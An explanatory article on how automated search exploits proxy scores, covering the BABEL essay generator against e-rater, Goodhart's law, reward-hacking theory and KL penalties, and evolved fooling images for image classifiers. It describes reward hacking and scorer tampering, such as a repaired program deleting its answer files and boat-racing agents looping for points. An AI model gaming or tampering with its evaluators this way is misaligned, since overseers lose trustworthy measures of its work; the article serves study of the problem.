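# How automated search exploits proxy scoring functions, and how such proxies can be validated

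## What a proxy score is and how automated search uses it

A proxy scoring function assigns a number to something whose real quality is slow, expensive or impossible to measure directly. Exam boards use such functions to grade essays, chemists use them to rank molecules before anyone makes one, and AI developers use them to rate language models' answers. A computer can also search for whatever scores highest, but such searches often return things that score close to the maximum and have little of the quality the score stands for. Essay grading shows how poor work can score high, and the example requires no knowledge of machine learning.

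### Nonsense essays with top marks

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-grading software in the 1960s, used the word "trin" for an intrinsic quality of interest, such as how aptly a student chooses words. He called something a computer could count in its place, such as the share of words missing from a list of common ones, a "prox". The writing teacher Les Perelman writes in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the method had changed little fifty years later. His main example is e-rater, the grading program of Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. E-rater judged vocabulary by how rare and long the words were, and organisation by the number and average length of the paragraphs. A linear regression, fitted to essays that human readers had marked, gave each measure a weight, and the weighted sum became the grade.

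In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of well-formed but meaningless sentences. They worked largely from a published description of e-rater and finished in four weekly meetings. One essay that got a 6, the highest grade, includes the words "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." A GRE practice website ran 38 of the essays through e-rater. According to Perelman's list in *BABEL Generator*, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. Length seems to explain much of the difference in grades. Fourteen of the 16 top essays had 950 to 999 words, and the four that got a 4 were the shortest, all under 540. To make the longer essays, Perelman generated two texts from the same keywords and shuffled their paragraphs together.

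In this case the *target*, the property people want, was good writing. The *proxy*, the measurable score used in its place, was e-rater's grade. Each essay was a *candidate*, which is any input, answer, design or program that a proxy scores. The gibberish was an *exploit*, which is a candidate, or a feature of one, that raises the proxy without improving the target. AI researchers also call this kind of exploitation reward hacking.

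In essays written in earnest, word count carries information about quality, because people who write well under time pressure tend to write more. Perelman compares such proxies to the bookshelves in a stranger's house. Full shelves suggest a well-read owner, but a decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

ETS researchers confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions, and e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. They then trained a detector that separated BABEL essays from genuine ones without error on 41,260 test essays. The detector flagged fewer than 100 of 434,656 essays from real exams.

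It is less clear how much the weakness mattered in practice. Students cannot run BABEL in an exam hall, and on the GRE a human also marked each essay, with a second human marking it if the first disagreed with the machine. In an earlier ETS study, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer ones, and 80 to 90% of the grades did not change. Perelman replies that 5% is a small share and that coaching schools can teach students to pad their essays far more heavily.

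Later graders have different weak points. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) examined two neural-network graders, which gave one BABEL essay 22 and 18 points out of 30, even though the stricter one penalized rare words. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a grader built on a large language model resisted cruder tricks well, rejecting over 90% of answers that were only filler, such as "I don't know", or that tried to persuade the grader to pass them. Padding may be harder to prevent. According to *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), repeated text can still inflate the scores of graders that use transformers, the network design behind today's language models.

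### How a search finds high scores

Perelman's team read how the grader worked and designed exploits for it by hand. A *search* is any automatic procedure that generates candidates and keeps or improves the ones with high scores. It can find exploits without information about how the grader works, and it keeps them as readily as real improvements because both raise the score. *Search pressure* is how strongly a search selects for high scores, and people often measure it by the number of candidates the search tries.

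The scorer can take several forms. A *surrogate model* learns from past measurements to predict the result of a costly experiment. A *reward model* learns from human preferences to score the outputs of another model. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. An *evaluator* is a program that runs a candidate and returns its score. Search methods differ in how much they require of the scorer.

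The simplest method is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates from some source, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Someone who ran BABEL a hundred times and handed in the essay with the best grade would be using best-of-n. The method needs only a ranking, and no candidate influences the next. Even so, the top of a large batch tends to contain candidates that the scorer overrates. The next section explains the arithmetic behind this.

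A *genetic algorithm* builds on what it has already found. It keeps a population of candidates and takes it through many generations. Suppose the candidates are lists of numbers that control a simulated robot's legs, and the score is the distance the robot walks before it falls. One generation runs like this:

1. The simulator runs every controller in the population and records its distance.
2. The algorithm picks parents, with better odds for the controllers that went farther.
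3. It makes children by joining part of one parent's list to part of another's, and then changes a few numbers at random (mutation).
4. The children replace some or all of the old population, and the next generation starts.

None of these steps depends on how the scorer works inside. But a run may take many thousands of evaluations, so each one has to take little time and compute, which is often why people use a proxy instead of the target. The discussion of image experiments below covers MAP-Elites, a variant that keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds.

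Researchers in evolutionary computing had long swapped stories about searches whose top-scoring results were not what they wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of these stories, chosen from 90 submissions. In one, the computer scientist Karl Sims hoped to evolve virtual creatures with clever limbs or a snake-like crawl. He scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over.

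*Gradient ascent* uses the slope of the score to decide how to change the input. If the score changes smoothly with the input, as it mostly does in a neural network, calculus gives the slope for every part of the input at once. For an image, each slope measures how much the score would change if one pixel grew slightly brighter. The search shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the score, and repeats. In symbols, it replaces the input x with x + η∇S(x), where S is the score, ∇S(x) is the list of slopes and η sets the step size. This usually takes far fewer trials than random mutation. But in its basic form it requires access to the network's inner workings as well as its outputs, and it fails where the score moves in jumps, as when a program either passes a test or does not.

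*Reinforcement learning* improves the system that produces the candidates. An agent, such as a game-playing program or a language model, makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The agent doesn't need slopes from the scorer, but it does need rewards for partial success, because it can't learn if it always scores zero. This is another reason people use proxies. In the dungeon game NetHack, a win is easy to detect but too rare to give a learner a usable signal, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's points instead. At a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

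The NetHack case is one of 26 anecdotes from modern machine learning in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the evolutionary collection. In another, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same three targets. It never finished the course, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. The cases in both collections were chosen for their interest, so they can't be used to estimate how often a search goes wrong.

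The last method puts a language model inside the evolutionary loop. Random mutation works poorly on programs because most random changes break them. Instead, the language model receives some of the best programs so far, often with their scores, and writes a modified version. An evaluator runs the new program, and the loop keeps it if it scores well. The evaluator has to work unattended and return a number, and any error messages it prints can go into the next prompt. If the prompt also includes the scoring code, the model can tailor programs to that code, much as Perelman's team did with e-rater.

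### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and social scientists described the same problem in human institutions half a century ago. In the early 1970s, central banks began targeting the quantity of money in the economy to control inflation. That quantity can be defined in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had picked.

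The British economist Charles Goodhart drew this lesson at a conference in Sydney that year, saying that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In a later account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The popular, blunter version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, credits the sentence to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examinations in 1997. Here "target" means the proxy, the number that people try to hit, rather than the property they want.

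The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a related law, arguably before Goodhart. He held that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more this reliance will distort the activity the number is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, private contractors in Texarkana were paid to teach disadvantaged children according to the children's gains in test scores, and the contractors taught them the answers to test items.

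Both laws grew out of cases in which people respond to incentives. A genetic algorithm has no incentives, but John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that selection on any imperfect proxy is enough to create pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. They add that the failure is often only partial, a milder claim than Strathern's sentence.

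Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, use the term "overoptimisation" for cases where people rely on a metric so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful. Because the harm matters most for automated search, *overoptimisation* here means the stage at which the proxy still rises while the target falls. Before that stage the two may well rise together, so a proxy can look sound in early trials.

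### Exploits, overfitting and tampering

People often use "gaming the score" for three different things, and each needs its own remedy. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, helps to distinguish them. Its score is the number of tests that a repaired program passes. In one trial described by Lehman and colleagues, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, in which no number is out of order. In this exploit, the tests ran exactly as written, and a thousand new lists would have given the same perfect score.

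*Overfitting* is a fault of the sample. A repaired program overfits if, for example, it stores the answers to the ten lists in its test suite, so that it sorts those lists correctly but fails on every other list. The measure is sound but the sample is too small, so fresh lists reveal the failure. People can check for overfitting with a *held-out test*, which uses data or a scorer that the search never sees. New data of the same kind will not reveal an exploit, as the BABEL essays showed by scoring well on a hundred different questions. Revealing an exploit requires a different scorer or a *stress test*, which is a deliberate attempt to change the score without changing the target, or the target without changing the score. Perelman's experiment was a stress test of e-rater.

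*Tampering* means interfering with the scoring software or its files. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and every other candidate. The remedy is to block candidates' access to the files, since more test cases would not have helped.

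Some cases are hard to classify. In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher, evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The search soon produced a controller that applied an enormous braking force, which overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, so the computed force came out as zero and the landing was scored as perfectly gentle. This is an exploit because the controller only supplied an input that the scoring software mishandled and did not alter the software itself. Dharna and colleagues instead distinguish flawed scores from poorly constrained environments, and would probably put Feldt's controller in the second group, though they call the boundary fuzzy.

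## Why the highest-scoring candidate can have little merit

A simple sum captures most of the problem. For any candidate, let

U = V + E

where U is the proxy score, V is the target on the same scale, and E is the error, meaning everything that makes the score differ from the target. A BABEL essay with a 6 from e-rater had almost no V and a great deal of E.

### The optimizer's curse

The top score tends to be higher than that candidate's target value, even if the scorer's errors average out to zero for every candidate. The winner, the candidate with the highest score, scores at least as high as the best candidate, the one with the highest target value. On average, the best candidate's score equals its target value, which is at least as high as the winner's target value.

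1. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's score, or it would not have won.
2. The best candidate's score is right on average, because its errors average out to zero.
3. The best candidate's target value is at least as high as the winner's, by definition.

So the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as its target value, and higher if errors can change which candidate wins.

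Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and applied it to people who rank options by estimated value. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who trusts it expects 0.85 but gets zero. With 30 options the gap grows to about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The gap shrinks if the options' true values differ, and this pattern held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulation results in 2007.

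The problem is worse when some candidates' scores are less accurate than others'. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, whose estimates are typically off by $2, and five actions that each lose $20, whose estimates are typically off by $100. One of the losing actions gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

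Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value that was plausible beforehand, and pulls noisier estimates further. This would correct the choice in the example of the ten actions. But according to Arbital, the correction needs accurate figures for the size of the errors, and a wide search tends to find the candidates for which those figures are wrong.

### The same correlation with two different outcomes

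The harm from the curse depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a search scores a million candidates and keeps the one with the highest U. V follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E is independent of V and has the same mean and standard deviation.

If E is normal too, U is normal with variance 2. The largest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 4.9, so the winner's U is about 4.9 × √2, or 6.9. The general formula for the expected V of a candidate with score U is

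expected V = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

which here is half of U, or about 3.4. The truly best of the million has a V of about 4.9. The winner therefore has half the merit its score suggests, but it is still better than all but about three in 10,000 candidates.

Now let E follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance of 1. This distribution is also symmetric and bell-shaped, but has much heavier tails. The chance of an error above 10 is about one in 5,000, compared with less than one in 10²³ for the normal distribution. Among a million candidates, around 200 will have such an error, while hardly any will have a V above 5. The winner is almost certain to be the candidate with the largest error, and its U is typically between 50 and 100. Its expected V is about 0.06, so on average it is barely better than a candidate picked at random.

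| Proxy score U | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Winner of a million | 3.4 | 0.06 |

The correlation between U and V is 1/√2, or 0.71, in both cases. The two proxies also look much alike up to a score of 3, and fewer than two candidates in 100 score higher than that with either proxy. A developer who checked the proxy on 100 random candidates would be unlikely to notice which kind of error it had. A good correlation on ordinary candidates is therefore not enough to show that a proxy is suitable for use in a search.

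With heavy-tailed error, selecting for scores above about 3 is overoptimisation, because expected V falls as U rises. More search widens the gap between normal and heavy-tailed error. With a billion candidates, the expected V of the highest-scoring candidate would rise to about 4.3 under normal error and fall to 0.006 under heavy-tailed error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the same sum and call the two outcomes weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law. They find that proxy and target are negatively correlated among the top scores if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the target.

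### Four ways a proxy can fail

In the worked example, the candidates are fixed and the search only chooses among them. Real searches also reach candidates unlike those seen before, and people may change the thing they measure. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds.

- *Regressional* failure happens because selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get tall players who are not the best players.
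- *Extremal* failure happens when selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so the usual link between its readings and storm damage breaks down there.
- *Causal* failure happens when someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the target. A teacher who simply raises the grades does nothing for learning.
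- *Adversarial* failure happens when other people have their own goals and respond to the proxy. In a story that may be legend, the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

One case can belong to several kinds. The BABEL essays were far outside the region where e-rater's formula had worked (extremal), and Perelman's team put them there on purpose (adversarial). Automated search produces the first two kinds even when nobody has bad intentions, and it can also produce causal failures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answers whose length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no better.

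Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but the normal case above suggests it can be fairly mild. The more alarming theorems are about proxies that are systematically wrong.

### Proxies that leave something out

Many proxies measure only some of the things people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world that has several features, all of which people value. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. A machine maximises a proxy that rises with some of the features and is unaffected by the others.

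Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted feature further, use the freed resources to raise a counted one, and so increase the proxy score.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a content feed that has four valued features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The target is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. An even split gives each feature a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy adds up only revenue and engagement, and no feature can go below zero, maximising the proxy gives those two features about 7.1 each and the others nothing, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, the target rose at first and then fell, whichever pair of features the proxy included.

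The second, stronger theorem gives conditions under which the target eventually falls below any given level, whatever method the machine uses. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each feature brings diminishing returns or becomes steadily harder to increase.

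The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this theorem misses what goes wrong. His first objection is that it only applies if an omitted feature can fall far enough, and in practice there may be a floor. In his example, the target is the sum of two features, happiness and beauty. Neither can go below zero, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty can't exceed 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. That total is lower than at a starting point of 3 and 3, but slightly higher than at 2 and 2.

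His second objection is that the theorem's main condition excludes every target with a limit on how bad an outcome can be. Such targets are reasonable, and proxies can fail for them too, so the condition is too strong in this respect as well as too weak in another.

Neth replaces the condition with two simpler ones, which he thinks are often true. The first is that every best achievable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. If so, maximising the proxy can't reach a best state. The second is that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and any achievable state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A university department that maximises its number of publications might meet the second condition, if no number of papers could make up for their having no significance.

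These conditions are easier to judge than the original one because they only require comparing states. But like the original, they describe where the process ends and don't estimate how long it takes to get there. A search that stops after a thousand candidates may never get near that point.

### Ranking every option correctly

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask instead whether a proxy can be safe wherever the search goes. They study reinforcement learning, where the candidates are *policies*, meaning rules for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the target. If no such pair exists, moving to a policy with a higher proxy score can never lower the target score.

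Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

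If robots can choose at random, even the better of these two proxies can rank them differently from the target. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the target. A robot that cleans both the bedroom and the kitchen nine days out of ten scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the target.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the set of policies includes all the small random variations around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the target does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, so outside those two cases, the proxy and target will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in any region that has volume. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help, because that set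 has volume too. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, as long as the policies don't all behave identically.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". One reversed pair is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no search would ever come across it. The definition also counts pairs in which the proxy merely fails to reward something good, as with the robot that cleans nine days out of ten. The theorem therefore rules out a blanket guarantee for almost any proxy, but it doesn't show how often searches go wrong.

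*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. It starts from a base policy, such as the way people normally drive. The proxy must correlate with the target in the situations that arise under that policy, as average speed does with shorter commutes. Reward hacking occurs when maximising the proxy produces a lower target value than the base policy did. This definition fits the worked example well, because the proxy is trusted for its correlation with the target on ordinary candidates, and the definition allows for that trust to be misplaced.

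A proxy that is nearly right can still give its highest score to behaviour with little merit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy reward is correct everywhere except at one stepping stone towards the goal, where it gives a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. Because a very long wait follows the goal, an agent that maximises its average proxy reward will stay on the stepping stone and never go for the goal. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to the damage when an agent can collect the mistaken reward repeatedly.

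### Stopping early

If the target rises before it falls, one remedy is to stop optimising the proxy before the fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. They paired random target rewards with proxies that differed from the targets by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the target first rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure depends on their choice of worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

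In their geometric explanation, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the proxy's direction and the target's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, a step along the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to follow it. The proxy then rises more slowly, and the target may fall.

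This leads to a stopping rule. If the angle between the two directions is known to be at most θ, the search should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the target can't have started to fall by then, and the rule prevented every such fall in their experiments.

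Stopping early reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because the rule guards against every target within the angle θ, and most of them would have continued to improve. The guarantee also fails if θ is too small. The suggested estimate of θ comes from expert judgements of the target, so someone still has to validate the proxy before using the rule.

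### Staying close to the starting point

Developers of language models more often limit the search by penalising any departure from the original model. They usually measure the departure with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new distribution P over possible outputs and an original distribution Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all outputs x. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P favours outputs that were rare under Q. If a model always gives an answer that it used to give 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. Picking the best of n candidates gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, provided there are no ties, which is about 12.8 for a million. Training then maximises the expected proxy score minus β × D(P‖Q), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

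The hope is that a model close to the original will stay where the proxy is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether it does depends on the tails of the proxy's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed here if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target is light-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy score, arbitrarily little divergence from the original model and a target value no better than the original model's.

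Such a policy behaves like the original model almost all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. With the Student t error from the worked example, giving one output in 1,000 an error above 10,000 raises the average score by at least 10 and requires a divergence of only about 0.02. With normal error, the same change would require a divergence of about 50,000.

If the error and the target are independent and both light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, the target value of the best policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

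Whether the error is independent of V matters as much as how heavy its tails are. Kwa and colleagues use an example to show that an unbiased proxy with light-tailed errors can still mislead. Suppose V is standard normal, and the score is exactly right for every candidate with V above 1 or below −1 but has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. Almost all of the very highest scores then go to candidates with V between −1 and 1, so the winner's V hardly ever exceeds 1, however large the search.

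Kwa and colleagues used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from a language model and see which case applies in practice. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed error. But Gao and colleagues had measured overoptimisation in reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and target are not independent. They also note that their theorem proves only that the bad policies exist. Training may not find them, and a cap on the reward would exclude them. But a cap can also do harm, for example by giving a trading program no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

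Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual penalty has another weakness, because it compares the actions two policies take, and small changes in action can lead to very different situations. They propose penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches instead. Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL penalty on those situations has the same flaw when the error is heavy-tailed.

### When maximising a proxy is harmless

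Some proxies can be optimized hard without ruining the target. When proxy and target are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest score is still the best strategy, an observation that Arbital credits to Garrabrant. The winner's target value tends to fall short of its score because of the optimizer's curse, but no other choice based on the score would do better on average. The same holds for any proxy whose expected target value keeps rising with the score. With heavy-tailed error, the expected target value stops rising, and the best choice in the worked example is a candidate with a score of about 3.

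A proxy can also omit something valuable and still have the same maximum as the target. In one of Neth's examples, two features take the same amount of resources, and one is worth twice as much as the other. Maximizing a proxy that counts only the more valuable feature puts all the resources into that feature, which also maximizes the target. Using a proxy to choose from a short list is fairly safe too if the options differ widely in value, because errors are less likely to change their order.

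Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to make an incomplete proxy safe. The machine can hold every omitted feature at its current level, so that a well-chosen proxy rises only when the target does. Or people can regularly update the proxy to include the features that matter most at the time. Neth objects that both remedies assume people can measure features that were left out because they were hard to measure.

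His own, more modest suggestion is to maximise the proxy, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether the target is going up or down. He concedes that even this can be difficult, because the harm may appear late or have some other cause.

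## Evolved images that image classifiers accept with near-certainty

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a confidence for each class on a fixed list, such as "starfish" or "baseball", with the confidences adding up to 100%. A search can use the confidence in "starfish" as a proxy for how well a picture shows a starfish. Anyone can then judge at a glance how well the highest-scoring picture shows one.

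Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such searches against two classifiers. AlexNet had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet from 1.3 million labelled examples. LeNet had learned to read handwritten digits from the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The team hoped to evolve recognisable pictures but mostly got images of abstract patterns or static, many of which the classifiers labelled with more than 99% confidence. They called these *fooling images*.

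### One champion for each class

The main search was *MAP-Elites*, a genetic algorithm that keeps an archive of the best candidate of each kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the example of a search for fast robots. The user picks features such as height and weight and divides each into ranges, and the archive keeps the fastest robot found for every combination. Nguyen and colleagues instead gave each class one place in the archive. Starting from random images, the search repeated three steps:

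1. The algorithm picks a random image from the archive and mutates a copy of it.
2. The classifier returns its confidence in every class.
3. If the new image beats the record for any class, it becomes that class's champion.

The same evolved image could score highest for several classes, and related classes often ended up with similar top images. The top images for three types of lizard, for example, shared one kind of pattern. Searching for one class at a time gave the same results but needed more computation. Dharna and colleagues describe a later MAP-Elites search for prompts that make language models misbehave, which also found prompts that fooled its scorer.

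The results depended heavily on how the search represented an image. With *direct encoding*, an image is a list of numbers that mutate independently, with 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for an ImageNet picture. The search starts from static and produces images that still look like it.

The alternative encoding was a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Running it for every pixel draws the image. Its nodes apply simple functions such as sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. A single mutation can therefore change the whole picture in a regular way. Visitors to the website PicBreeder, who choose which pictures to breed, had already used this encoding to produce recognisable objects. AlexNet's top label for these pictures was often related to the name a visitor had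 given them.

### Confidence on digits and photographs

LeNet was easy to fool. With either encoding, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, and the images looked nothing like handwritten digits.

AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, its median confidence was only 21.6%, although the best image in each of 45 classes scored at least 99%. CPPN images reached a median confidence of 88.1% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly was 86.7%, so a confidence threshold could not have separated the evolved patterns from those photographs.

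Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, starting from the average training image with a little noise added. It reached 99.99% confidence with images that were again mostly unrecognisable. Adding penalties that favoured fainter or smoother images made some objects easier to recognise but slightly lowered confidence.

The CPPN patterns contained features of their target classes. The "starfish" had orange on blue, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many patterns repeated such a feature, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. This suggests that the classifier responded more to the parts of objects than to how the parts were arranged. Images that it confidently labeled as dogs or cats were the hardest to evolve. One possible reason is that ImageNet has so many breeds, and a pattern that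 raises the confidence in one spaniel breed tends to raise it in others.

Many images also fooled a second network. When two ImageNet classifiers had the same design and training data but different random starting weights, 64% of the images evolved on one got the same top label from the other. Both classifiers gave at least 99% confidence to only 6%. For digits, the figures were 46% and 27%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, about a fifth of the images kept their label, far above the one in a thousand expected by chance. A second classifier would therefore have exposed most of these images, but not all.

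Using the extra classifiers in the search itself offered less protection. When the score was the average confidence of three networks, evolution still found images that scored at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes in 4,000 generations.

### Why confidence is high far from any photograph

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that classifiers accept the evolved images because they are *discriminative* models, which learn only how to tell the classes apart. Such a model divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class, and photographs of starfish may take up only a tiny part of the starfish region. A search that moves away from the boundaries can end up deep inside the region but far from any photograph, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart. A *generative* model would also estimate how likely an image is to occur, and could lower its confidence in unlikely ones.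 The team could not test this because the generative models of 2014 could not handle ImageNet.

The formula for confidence makes the problem worse. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores with the softmax function:

confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between their raw scores. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show how large gaps arise in networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually stays within one region, so the gap almost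 always grows with distance and the confidence approaches 100%.

Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so an image can move only a limited distance away. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee arbitrarily high confidence for such bounded inputs. The theorem explains a tendency towards high confidence, and the experiments show that images can often reach it within these limits.

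### How adversarial examples differ

An *adversarial example* starts as a real image that the classifier labels correctly. A change too small for people to notice then makes the classifier mislabel it, for instance as "library" instead of "lion". The score changes but the target does not, because the picture still shows a lion. A fooling image can be made without a starting photograph, and it gets a high score for an object it doesn't show.

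The highest-scoring images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved differed greatly from class to class. They had considered it plausible that evolution would produce nearly the same image for every class, if tiny changes can switch a label.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) treats the two phenomena as opposite ends of one scale. Borji's method changes a photograph a great deal while ensuring that the classifier keeps the original label. On small colour photographs, the accuracy of five volunteers fell from 85% to 8%, while the classifier's stayed at 100%. Five people are too few for a precise figure, but the gap is very large. Training a classifier to resist adversarial examples didn't protect it from this method. One such classifier got 45% of adversarial examples right, compared with none for the ordinary version, but Borji's method still succeeded against it every time.

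### Retraining on the fooling images

A natural fix is to train the classifier on the images that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added CPPN fooling images to the training set as an extra class, trained a new classifier, and ran the search again.

Training MNIST classifiers to recognize fooling images as an extra class did not protect them from new ones. The team trained a series of 15 classifiers, each with fooling images evolved against its predecessors, until the extra class made up about a quarter of the training data. Median confidence in the evolved images fell to 73% and 76% for two classifiers in the series, but was 99.15% for the last one.

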